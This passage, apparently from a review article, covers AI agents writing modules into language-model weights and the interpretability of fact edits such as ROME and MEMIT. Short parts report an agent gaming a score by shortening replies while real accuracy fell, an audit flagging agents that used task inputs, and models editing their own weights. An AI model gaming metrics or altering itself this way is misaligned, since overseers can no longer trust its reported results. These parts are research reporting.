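|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps of 7 objects | 99.2 / 99.2 | 92.7 / 99.7 | 80.9 / 15.6 | 28.5 / 12.9 |
| Liars | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 99.4 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 55.8 / 53.6 |
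| Walks | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 91.7 | 95.1 / 92.3 | 76.2 / 77.1 |
| Logical expressions | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.3 / 98.3 | 97.3 / 95.8 |
| Multiplication, 13 to 20 digits | 100.0 / 100.0 | not tested | 0.5 / 0.4 | not tested |

LoRA nearly matched the modules on several tasks with the usual wording. With new wording, its scores fell much more than theirs did. The modules had an advantage there because the agent's manual described the kinds of changes to expect.

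Rivadeneira Quintero then combined modules for six BIG-Bench Hard subtasks in one model. The benchmark score is the average over 24 subtasks, each rescaled so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100. The combination raised Qwen's score from 19.95 to 41.05 and Gemma's from 10.25 to 32.86. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is more than four times the size of the Qwen host, scores at most 35.01. The edited Qwen model's results on the other 18 subtasks were identical to those of the unedited host, so its whole gain came from near-perfect scores on the six subtasks, not from better reasoning in general.

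The combined models also gave exactly the same next-token probabilities as their hosts on 1,023,000 tokens of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, when both ran at the same numerical precision. Precision matters because running the unedited Qwen in 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic changed its top prediction at about 2.4 percent of positions. The LoRA adapters did change the predictions, by an average KL divergence of 0.13 in Qwen and 1.18 in Gemma.

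### Where the modules failed

Five of the 50 sessions on multiplication and reasoning reached a 12-hour limit without producing a module, although each had used at most 19 of its 50 passes. Four of the 45 finished modules had side effects. The worst on WikiText, a module for walks in Gemma, changed the top prediction at 44 of every 10,000 positions. A multiplication module for Gemma had an average KL divergence of zero on WikiText but lost 2.2 points on IFEval, an instruction-following test. Testing on unrelated prose can therefore miss side effects that appear when prompts look more like the module's trigger.

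New wording also caused failures. An early module for tracking objects worked on its practice variants but scored 31, 30 and 25 percent on rewritten problems with three, five and seven objects. The practice variants had changed only names and single words, while the rewritten problems changed the sentence structure. Rivadeneira Quintero added this lesson to the manual and repeated the ten tracking sessions. In the final test, 29 of 35 reasoning modules kept 100 percent accuracy on rewritten problems, and the lowest score was 76.8 percent. The combined Gemma model correctly answered all rewritten walk problems in which the walker always faces forward, but only 57.7 percent of those with turns. Nobody has tested the modules on wording that the manual did not anticipate.

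Modules can also interfere with each other. No multiplication module for Gemma could be added to the combined model, because each one either gave different answers there or changed the tracking module's answers. Hardware matters too. On a laptop's graphics processor, three of the five multiplication modules for Qwen failed to change the host's wrong answer to a sample problem.

The audit described earlier, carried out by a separate AI agent, found that the final weights in 21 of the 55 sessions depended on small numerical searches. In 27 others, the agent that wrote the module used only closed-form calculations, and in the remaining seven it tried a search and discarded the result. Success rates were about the same in all three groups, so the searches probably do not explain why the modules work. In two sessions, the agent that wrote the module used task inputs, but not their answers, to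 decide where a host attention head should attend. Rivadeneira Quintero excluded those two modules from the combined models.

### Editing a model out of its loops

The best-known edit to existing weights fixed a fault in Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often repeats the same reasoning until it reaches its length limit. Takehi and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the model's mathematics. Astra changed 0.016 percent of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

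The edit itself is simple. As TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* shows, it subtracts a single direction from the output weights of 64 neurons in each of two layers, 15 and 19. If $v_u$ is the value vector of neuron $u$ and $d$ is the direction, the new value is

$$v_u' = v_u - \beta_u d,$$

where $\beta_u$ sets the amount for each neuron. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains that the residual stream shifts in a consistent direction when the model loops, and the edited layers push it the opposite way. Before the edit, 93.0 percent of answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. After it, 33.1 percent did. The original score was about as high as the share of answers that the model finished, so the main problem was missing answers and not wrong ones. The edit also raised the IFEval score from 21.0 to 62.3 percent, because loops had been spoiling those answers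 too.

Astra took about eight hours to choose by trial and error which neurons to edit and by how much. Barry recognised this choice as a linear program, and a solver found a solution in a few minutes that worked as well and changed only an eighth as many weights. Adding a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs also stopped the loops, so the direction seems to matter more than which neurons write it.

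In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra edit the same model for mathematics three times. All three edits changed the MLP down-projection in layer 23, which the original edit had not changed. One edit changed 1,023 values, all in the output weights of a single neuron, and raised accuracy by 29.45 points. Another changed 1,981,083 values and raised it by 27.30 points, and the third changed 1,037,572 and raised it by 5.00 points. Across 16 searches covering seven benchmarks and two model sizes, Astra kept the original weights in six. One of the six was for mathematics in the 9-billion-parameter model, which already scored 97.7 percent.

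A model can also edit its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model access to its weights. Its best edit raised accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent, and again fewer answers ran out of tokens. In five of the first eight self-editing sessions, the model withdrew its edit after testing it. A 9-billion-parameter model from the same family submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero.

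### What the edits contain

An agent that receives examples of a task instead of a fault to fix often writes a mechanism that interpretability researchers already know, the *task vector*. This is the shift in the residual stream, at the last token of the prompt, that appears when the prompt includes examples of a task. Adding this shift when the prompt has no examples often makes the model perform the task. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave four AI editors 16 examples each of simple tasks, such as naming antonyms or doubling a number, without mentioning task vectors. In 89 of 138 runs, the editor's main strategy was to write a task vector into the weights, according to a language model that classified the editors' explanations.

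The cleanest version uses a few MLP neurons that were almost inactive before. Like the neurons in Sah's hosts, they multiply two readings of their input. The editor sets the weights for both readings to $\alpha k$, where $k$ detects the format of the prompt, and sets the output weights to $v/(\alpha\,\mathrm{SiLU}(\alpha))$, where $v$ is the task vector. For an input $h$ with $s = k \cdot h$, the neuron adds

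$$\frac{s\,\mathrm{SiLU}(\alpha s)}{\mathrm{SiLU}(\alpha)}\,v,$$

which is exactly $v$ when $s = 1$ and at most roughly $s^2 v$ when $s$ is small and positive. An input that matches the key at a tenth of full strength therefore receives about 1 percent of the task vector or less. This is usually harmless, but unlike the gates in the addition module it is not zero.

Skianis and Likas also compared the weights before and after 87 completed edits to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a check that does not depend on the editors' own accounts. They found this complete construction in 32 edits. In 17 more, the editor changed only the output weights of one MLP layer and kept the existing keys. The other 38 changed token embeddings or other matrices.

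The key usually detects the prompt's format rather than the task. The strongest neurons had a median activation of 6.1 on their own task and 4.0 on the other five, and did not respond to ordinary text. When the prompt changed from an "Input/Output" layout to a question-and-answer layout, the accuracy of Claude Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13 percent, while the original model with examples in its prompt still scored 89 percent. Telling Astra that the score would cover four wordings raised average accuracy across them from 32 to 78 percent. But accuracy on the original wording fell from 93 to 84 percent, and the typical edit grew to 8.7 million values.

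### Comparison with fine-tuning

On the six tasks, finished edits were about as accurate as fine-tuning, and many changed far fewer weights. With 16 examples in its prompt, the unedited model scored 89.3 percent. The next table gives average accuracy in percent. Its last column covers a stricter test in which the editors could use only those 16 task examples.

| Method | Values changed (median) | Finished runs | All runs | Only the 16 examples |
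|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8,512 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4,358,075 | 90.4 | 80.5 | not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 374,080 | 93.0 | 87.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 545,664 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 81.0 |
| LoRA | 22,020,064 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| Training all weights | 494,018,107 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 86.5 |

The last column suggests that much of the editors' success came from their prior knowledge. They could write extra antonyms or translations, which covered up to 98 percent of the hidden test inputs. Without these extra examples, every editor in the stricter test scored below LoRA, though Gemini came close. Skianis and Likas conclude that weight-space programming makes a change easier to read but not more accurate.

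Small edits were also less likely to raise perplexity by more than 5 percent. None of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 values did so, compared with 5 of the 14 that changed more than 10 million.

### Can edits to existing weights add an ability?

Takehi and colleagues tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and its mathematics score barely changed. They concluded that an edit could remove an obstacle to an existing ability but could not add a new ability.

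Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026), in *Edits Without Abilities*, tested weight edits by Claude Opus 5.5 on image-reading tasks. Most of the successful edits changed how the model writes. On English handwriting, the edit cut the word error rate from 0.35 to 0.20, but the character error rate only from 0.08 to 0.07. It made the model put a space before punctuation, as the reference transcripts do. On Arabic handwriting, one edit reduced the character error rate from 0.82 to 0.66, mainly by making the output more consistent. The agent calculated that even a perfect boost to the model's most likely token would raise the average probability of the correct token only from 0.269 to 0.30. No edit to the image-processing parts survived in any of the 12 runs.

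The same experiments show how an agent can improve a score without improving the skill behind it. On visual mathematics, a limit of 256 tokens cut off about two thirds of the replies, so the agent made the replies shorter. This raised the score on the practice problems, but accuracy on a separate, harder test fell from 24.8 percent to 19.9 percent with the smaller budget of passes and to 17.1 percent with the larger.

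Agents are also poor at judging in advance which kind of problem they face. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) scored AI agents from 0 to 1 on 42 tasks, with deductions for damage to other abilities. When agents had to tell a blocked ability from a missing one, three Claude models scored about 0.49 to 0.50, the level of guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.260. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.829 at writing small networks from scratch but 0.404 at repairing existing ones. The repair scores may be too low, because runs flagged by the automatic audit counted as zero until a person could review them, and the reference solutions for half of the 42 tasks used information that the agents did not have. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) also notes that WeightBench allowed each model only one or two attempts per task.

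Rivadeneira Quintero cites a project in which an agent wrote three-digit addition into the existing weights of GPT-2 small. In experiments by Skianis and Likas, Gemini used the spelling of every token in the vocabulary to compute a rule for counting the letters in a word, and wrote that rule into a 7-billion-parameter model. The edited model scored 100 percent, compared with 85.7 percent for the original with examples in its prompt. But the edit changed 7.06 billion values, almost the whole model. Another edit taught a small model to add 7 to any number but raised its perplexity from 17.3 to 752,686.

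Added parts avoid much of this conflict because they don't have to share weights with the host model's other abilities. Before adding a module for tracking objects, Rivadeneira Quintero checked that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct performed close to chance even when it reasoned step by step and had the algorithm in its prompt. The modules raised its score to about 99 percent. New abilities are therefore probably hard to install in existing weights mainly because those weights are already in use, not because agents cannot design the algorithms.

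### Where a planted mechanism ends

When a planted mechanism is built from added parts, the editor can list every head, neuron and gate in it. Deleting these parts restores the host model exactly, and they contribute nothing when the trigger is absent. Researchers can therefore test interpretability methods against an unusually precise boundary between the mechanism and the host, although the mechanism still depends on input from the host.

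An edit to existing weights also has an exact write site, but the new mechanism shares it with the old one. In the loop edit, each of the 128 neurons keeps its old key and most of its old value, so it still fires wherever it fired before, and its output now also pushes against looping. The 17 edits that changed only output weights have the same property. Subtracting the original weights isolates the numbers the edit added, but the two functions remain mixed because the neuron's activation multiplies the sum of the original and added weights.

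A part of an edit that looks like the whole mechanism may not be what produces the correct answers. Skianis and Likas took 47 edits that contained a recognisable task vector and applied only that part. In 37 cases it kept at least 90 percent of the edit's accuracy, and in 28 of those it was the entire edit. In five others, it had to be combined with the remaining changes. The last five edits contained a neuron with a clear key and value, but other weight changes produced the correct answers.

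## Whether a successful edit shows where knowledge was stored

Experiments give strong reasons to doubt that a layer must have held a fact if rewriting the layer changes it. An editor knows where the new mechanism went, but the old answer may have come from somewhere else. The assumption that the two places are the same motivated some of the best-known editing methods, which came before these experiments.

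### The original inference

Meng and colleagues built ROME to study how models store facts, not as a practical way to update them. Causal tracing had shown that restoring a middle-layer state at the subject's last token in a corrupted run often brings back the right answer. To test whether MLP layers were responsible, they repeated the tracing with the MLP outputs at that token frozen at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then had little effect, but restoring one in a higher layer worked almost as well as before. Freezing attention instead did not produce this contrast. Information about the subject therefore seems to pass through the middle MLP layers before the model can use it to answer.

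"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" hypothesised that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and output what the model has memorised about it, which attention in later layers then carries to the end of the prompt. The paper tested this by making ROME edits at different layers and tokens in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and generalization to paraphrases peaked at layer 18, within the range that causal tracing had identified. The paper took these results as evidence of where and how the model stores facts.

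"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also hypothesizes that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, an edit at layer 18 should succeed whether or not that layer held the original fact, which weakens the inference from a successful edit to where the fact was stored. The paper's comparison of tracing and editing also used averages over many facts, so it could not show that both favour the same layer for any particular fact.

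### Testing one fact at a time

Hase and colleagues made the comparison for individual facts. They selected 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one separately at nine of the model's 28 layers, from the first to the last. Their main measure was the *rewrite score*,

$$\frac{p'(o^*) - p(o^*)}{1 - p(o^*)},$$

where $p(o^*)$ and $p'(o^*)$ are the probabilities of the new answer before and after the edit. The score is 0 if the edit changes nothing and 1 if the new answer becomes certain. Raising the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5.

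For the same facts, they used causal tracing to measure how much of the lost probability could be recovered at each layer. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit GPT-J. Yet ROME's average rewrite score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

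In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent. ROME succeeded at almost every layer except the last, so much of the variance probably comes from that layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. Paraphrase scores vary more for other reasons. The choice of layer explained 27.9 percent of their variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3 percent, so tracing still added little.

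Tracing may be a better guide to some other kind of edit. Hase and colleagues tried four more tasks, as well as fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight could move. The table gives the percentage of variance in the rewrite score that each regression explained.

| Editing task | ROME, layer only | ROME, layer and tracing | Fine-tuning five layers, layer only | Fine-tuning five layers, layer and tracing |
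|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 94.7 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Restore the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 29.4 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Make the true answer less likely | 85.7 | 85.8 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| Make the true answer more likely | 88.0 | 88.0 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| Produce the true answer despite noise on the subject | 42.2 | 42.5 | 63.4 | 66.6 |

The result for making the true answer less likely fits the storage claim especially poorly, because knowing a fact's location should help most when erasing it. The largest gain, 3.2 points, came from the task in the last row, which copies the conditions of causal tracing and has little practical use.

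Another possibility is that every layer holds part of each fact. For 74 of the 652 facts, however, the tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers, and among those facts tracing added only 0.2 points for ROME. The main finding also held for GPT-2 XL, for the zsRE questions, and when the experimenters located facts by setting activations to zero. It may not hold for larger models or for knowledge that does not fit a short English prompt.

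Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to do so. Because the residual stream adds up contributions from all layers, an edit at one layer may override what several others wrote. They find this puzzling, since later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. Meng and colleagues cite 2021 work by Zhao and colleagues to show how little changing the order of layers affects a model's behaviour, while Hase and colleagues cite the same work to show how much damage reordering can do.

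Informal tests also suggest that ROME overrides an answer without removing the old knowledge. The forum post *But is it really in Rome?* describes an edit that made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited model said "English" when the prompt contained her name, but still said "French" when the prompt identified her by a film she had appeared in. The old association evidently survived the edit, though a few prompts can't show where it was stored.

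Causal tracing did help identify the subject's last token as the place to edit. But Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing a fact and choosing which layer to edit are different problems.

### Further evidence from one of ROME's authors

Hase and colleagues discussed their conclusions with Kevin Meng and David Bau, who helped develop ROME. Bau later co-wrote *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024), which applied ROME to Mamba, a recurrent language model with no attention heads or separate MLP layers. Each Mamba block has one matrix that feeds the recurrent memory, another that controls a gate, and a third that writes the output to the residual stream.

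Edits to any of the three matrices worked across a broad range of early and middle layers, which Sen Sharma and colleagues say matches what Hase and colleagues found. But edits to the gate and output matrices generalized worse after about layer 43, and edits to the recurrent path generalized poorly in early layers. Both patterns matched the results of an experiment that blocked each path in turn and measured how much causal effect remained.

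Tracing was a less reliable guide to which matrix to edit. The gate looked promising because its causal effect was concentrated at the subject's last token, like that of MLP layers in transformers, but gate edits failed abruptly at some middle layers. Editing the output matrix gave the best results. That matrix had a stronger effect than the gate at the subject's last token, but its effect was also strong at the end of the prompt.

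This is a fair defence of tracing as a rough guide to where edits work on average. It is consistent with the results for GPT-J, where the choice of layer also mattered a great deal. But Sen Sharma and colleagues compared averages, so their results do not show that tracing can locate an individual fact.

### How a direction can work without carrying the fact

Makelov and colleagues offer a mechanical explanation for edits that succeed in the "wrong" layer. It starts with activation patching along a single direction. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be an MLP layer's neuron activations on two prompts, and let $v$ be a vector of length one. Patching from A into B along $v$ gives

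$$x_B' = x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\,v.$$

Patching along $v$ can make the model give A's answer to prompt B even if $v$ doesn't carry the relevant information, because $v$ can be the sum of two directions that do nothing when patched separately. Activations along a *disconnected* direction differ between the prompts but can't affect the output, because the down-projection maps that direction to zero. Activations along a *dormant* direction could change the output but are the same on both prompts. Patching along the sum uses the difference along the disconnected direction to change the activation along the dormant one, which changes the output.

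For example, suppose a network takes an input $x$, has three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third determines the output. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the units from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes 5. The patch produces the expected answer without changing the third unit, which normally carries it.

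The down-projection in GPT-2 small maps 3,072 activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues argue that when an MLP layer lies between two components that pass information through the residual stream, it is likely to contain a suitable pair of directions, one that reflects this information without affecting the output and one that can change the output. The layer's neurons read the stream, so their activations vary with the information even if the layer contributes nothing to the task. Because the down-projection has full rank, some pattern of activations will make the layer write any chosen vector to the stream.

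Makelov and colleagues tested this on sentences that introduce two people, Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John hands something to. GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find a direction in that layer that, when patched, removed 46.7 percent of the model's preference for the correct name. Without its disconnected part, the direction removed only 13.5 percent. Patching the whole layer strengthened the preference by 8 percent.

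When they repeated the search with random MLP weights, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, because a random layer cannot have learned anything about names. The effect depends mainly on the layer's position between components that do the task.

The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patches along learned directions could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Removing the disconnected part of those directions stopped the patches from working, and patching the entire MLP activation had almost no effect.

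### The link to rank-one edits

Makelov and colleagues compared the rank-one edit $W + ab^\top$, which adds $(b \cdot x)\,a$ to the layer's output, with an intervention that leaves the weights alone and changes the activations:

$$x \;\to\; x - (v \cdot x)\,v.$$

The vector $v$ can have any length. The intervention changes the output by $-(v \cdot x)\,Wv$. Adding the rank-one matrix $-(Wv)v^\top$ to $W$ produces the same change, so every such intervention has an equivalent rank-one edit.

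Going the other way is harder, because ROME chooses $a$ and $b$ separately, while a single vector $v$ has to determine both what the intervention responds to and what it writes. Makelov and colleagues obtained the closest match with a vector of the form

$$v = \alpha W^{+}a + u, \qquad Wu = 0,$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$ and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term makes the layer write in the direction of $a$, since $Wv = \alpha a$. The second term lies in the *null space* of $W$, the set of disconnected directions, so it can't change what the layer writes. It can still change when the layer writes it. That freedom lets them choose $u$ so that $-\alpha(v \cdot x)$ stays close to $b \cdot x$ on typical activations.

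For CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, the intervention closely matched the ROME edit from layer 20 to layer 35. In those layers, the two had similar rewrite scores and disturbed the layer's output to a similar degree, and $v$ was nearly parallel to $b$. The equivalence is therefore approximate and holds for a range of layers, not for rank-one edits in general.

When Makelov and colleagues then removed $u$ from the intervention, all the rewrite scores fell below 0.001. The remaining vector could still write in the right direction, but it no longer responded strongly enough to the subject. The intervention worked only if it read directions that do not affect the unedited layer's output.

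This control altered the intervention that approximates ROME, not the ROME edit. Removing the null-space part of $b$ while keeping $a$ would be a different experiment. Still, the two interventions match closely, so ROME probably also relies on these directions in the same layers. The three-unit network shows how a weight edit can do this. Raising the first unit's output weight from 0 to 4 makes the network return 5 for an input of 1, through a unit that previously had no effect.

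This explains why ROME can work in a layer that did not store the fact. The layer's activations have to distinguish the subject from others, and later layers have to respond to what the edit writes. Both conditions can hold even if the layer did not supply the old answer. Opening a new pathway is acceptable for an edit, because the purpose is to change the model, but the new pathway is not evidence about the old one.

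### When a part has more effect than the whole

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their result might have another explanation, in which the MLP layer contains two directions that both carry the information but normally cancel each other. Patching one would then disrupt a real balance within the network. They consider this less likely, partly because of the result with random weights, but concede that the field has no agreed definition of a true mechanistic explanation. Wu and colleagues have disputed Makelov and colleagues' interpretation, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026).

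Tanyel and Ayvaz prove a general rule that holds under either reading. If a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the example with Mary and John, patching one direction had an effect of 46.7 percent, while patching the whole layer had an effect of −8 percent. If the approximation held there, patching the rest of the layer would have an effect of about −55 percent. A strong effect from one direction therefore doesn't mean that the layer as a whole contributes to the answer.

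They trace most of the excess to how researchers train the direction. Many methods reward a larger effect without limit. One direction trained this way, on film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, was applied at the last state before the output. It moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When the only change to the method was to train directions to match the effect of replacing the input, their effects came close to that target across fourteen models. At some sites inside the network, directions trained with the unlimited objective had effects even though patching the whole state there had no significant effect.

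These experiments concern learned directions in activations, but ROME's search for a value has a similar objective. It rewards a high probability for the new answer, regardless of how much the chosen layer normally contributes to such answers. A rewrite score of 99 percent therefore partly measures what optimization can make a layer do.

### Edits at random attention heads

Wang and Veitch show how much the strength of an edit can affect conclusions about location. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method trained a classifier on each head's activations, selected the 16 heads that best separated true from false answers, and added a fixed vector to each one's output. These simple edits worked much better on the selected heads than on random sets of 16, where they often had no noticeable effect. This seems to be good evidence that the selected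 heads are special.

The comparison has a flaw, however: the same activations determine both which heads to choose and which vectors to add. A head with a poor classifier also gets a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. For a layer with concatenated head outputs $o$ and output matrix $W$, the edit adds

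$$(a \cdot o)\,Wb$$

to the residual stream, where $b$ is zero except at the chosen heads. Like a ROME edit, it has rank one in each layer, but gradient training sets both vectors.

Trained edits at the 16 selected heads balanced truthfulness and informativeness about as well as edits trained across all the heads. Many random sets of 16 did equally well, including sets that had looked useless with the simple edits. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads, each edited alone, also matched training across all heads, though none of the five had an accurate classifier.

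The other 19 single heads did not match it, so some locations are easier to edit than others. The selected heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers rather than what it writes. Truthfulness may be more widely distributed than a single fact, and these are trained edits to attention, so the result does not transfer directly to ROME. But it does show that an edit to just one head can have the best possible effect on behaviour without identifying a unique source of that behaviour.

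### What an edit does locate

These results show that a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model stores a fact, because an edit can succeed whether or not the edited layer held the fact. Models may still keep facts in the middle MLP layers. Better evidence would show that a location is necessary for the old answer, or at least that other locations cannot do the same job. Someone who only wants to insert a new fact can avoid the problem by trying edits at several layers and keeping the one that works best.

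Researchers still know where the planted fact was written, because subtracting the original matrix from the edited one leaves $ab^\top$ regardless of where the old answer came from. If an editor changes layer 6 of GPT-J so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a researcher can check whether an interpretability method identifies layer 6 when it explains the answer "Rome". The edit cannot be used to check an explanation of the original answer, "Paris", because it does not show where that answer came from.

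The edit also changes which directions are disconnected. For a direction $u$ in the null space of the original matrix,

$$(W + ab^\top)u = (b \cdot u)\,a.$$

Unless $b \cdot u$ is zero, the direction $u$, which had no effect in the original model, now makes the layer write part of the new value, so patching along $u$ acts on the planted mechanism. A researcher who uses disconnected directions to judge whether a result is genuine must therefore calculate them from the edited weights.

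## How unedited layers turn an edit into an answer

A ROME edit writes its new value at the subject's last token, but the model gives its answer at the end of the prompt. In "Marie Curie discovered", attention heads in later layers must carry the signal from "Curie" to "discovered" for the model to give the new answer, "krypton". The circuit for that answer must therefore include heads that the edit did not change.

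### From the subject to the end of the prompt

ROME writes at the subject's last token because that is the first position that can attend to the whole name. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that this reason doesn't apply to masked diffusion models, where attention runs in both directions. The edited layer can't be too close to the output, because some attention heads have to remain above it. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) also found that ROME generalizes worse in higher layers, where the keys for one subject differ more between phrasings.

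Let $s$ be the position of the subject's last token and $T$ the end of the prompt. Suppose the edit has added a vector $\delta$ at $s$ and changed nothing at other positions. If a later head has attention weights $a$ before the edit and $a'$ after it, then, leaving normalization aside, its output at $T$ changes by

$$\Big[\,a'_{Ts}\,\delta \;+\; \sum_{j}\,(a'_{Tj}-a_{Tj})\,x_j\Big]\,W_{OV}.$$

The first term is the new content that the head reads at the subject. The second is zero unless the edit changes the head's attention weights. A head can therefore deliver the new answer even if its attention weights stay the same.

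*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces a ROME edit that made a GPT-2 model answer "Intel". Before the edit, head 3 in layer 15 attended to the word "controller" in the prompt and wrote "controller" at the last token. After the edit, the same head wrote "Intel", which became the top candidate at that layer. Fine-tuning the first layer for the same fact instead made that layer's MLP promote "Intel" strongly by itself. With either edit, the model also answered "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server.

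### The strength of the new signal

Holmov and colleagues measured this path over 1,000 samples with the *logit lens*, which multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix to show which tokens it promotes. In GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME edited contributed 4.55 to the logit of the new answer, whereas before the edit it had contributed 0.13 to that of the original answer. Attention contributions jumped in the layers that followed. In Llama 3.2 3B, the jump came later, in layers 19 to 21. MLP layers above the edit behaved much as they had before. Holmov and colleagues call the jump *overattention*, but a larger contribution does not prove that a head attends more to the subject, because its contribution to a logit combines both terms of the formula.

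The edited answers are also unusually probable. In GPT-2 XL, original answers had an average probability of 0.045 before editing, while new answers averaged 0.87 after ROME and 0.61 after MEMIT. Part of this gap probably comes from facts that GPT-2 XL barely knew. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports an average of 0.39 for facts the model knows and 0.98 for facts written with a batch version of ROME. It attributes the excess to the search for the value vector, which continues after the new answer is already the most likely one. Stopping the search at that point lowered the average for edited facts to 0.47. In Llama 3 8B, the same change raised efficacy after 10,000 edits from 85.0 to 93.0 percent. Much of the signal's strength therefore comes from how long the optimizer runs, and edits can succeed without that extra strength.

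Repeated edits can also make the edited layers' outputs much larger than those of the rest of the network. After 10,000 MEMIT edits in Llama 3 8B, the outputs of the five edited layers made up 85 percent of the total length of all the vectors that components added to the residual stream.

### One mask for many edits

To find out whether different edits depend on the same weights, Holmov and colleagues trained a binary mask that sets some of the edited matrix's weights to zero. They trained one mask on 3,000 ROME edits covering ten relations, with a separate edited matrix for each fact. Training kept the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model. It also penalized masks that removed more than a tenth of the weights or did not make the old answer at least about 20 times as probable as the new one. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once and masked only the last edited layer.

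An edit counts as reversed in the table if the model again assigns the old answer a higher probability than the new one. The last column uses a stricter test, which requires the top prediction to match the unedited model's.

| Edit and host model | Weights removed from the layer (%) | Training edits reversed (%) | Unseen edits reversed (%) | Unseen edits, original top prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
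| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 83 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 90 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 87 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 82 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8 | 87 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 88 | 70 | 60 |

With the mask in place, the attention jumps in later layers disappeared. When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask active while making new ROME edits, the success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent. They conclude that edits share a necessary mechanism, which suppresses the old fact without overwriting it.

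Other researchers have reproduced the reversal itself. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained such masks for five editing methods, including AlphaEdit, in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. The masks restored the original top prediction for 62 to 83 percent of unseen edits.

### Does the mask uncover the old answer or create it?

Training rewarded the mask for producing old answers, so the mask might have learned to supply them itself. It can't have memorized the answers to unseen facts, but it could have learned to favour common ones, since the 3,000 training facts have only 236 distinct original answers. Holmov and colleagues tested this in part by applying the ROME mask to ten new relations. It reversed 77 percent of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59 percent in Llama 3.2. Familiar answers therefore can't explain most of the effect in GPT-2 XL, though they may explain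 some of it in Llama.

A more serious problem is that zeroing a weight deletes its original value along with the update, and the edit had hardly changed most of the weights that the mask zeroed. In GPT-2 XL, the average update at those positions was a tenth of the average over the whole matrix. In a separate test, Holmov and colleagues selected the largest weights in the edited matrix and either zeroed them or restored their original values. Zeroing reversed far more edits. If reversal came only from removing the edit, restoring the original values should have worked at least as well. Some of the mask's effect therefore probably comes from damaging the original layer in a way that helps reverse the edit. The experiments also lack a random mask of the same size for comparison.

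The disappearance of the attention jumps is weak evidence about their role, because the mask also removes the large signal at the edited layer. Later heads therefore can't carry that signal.

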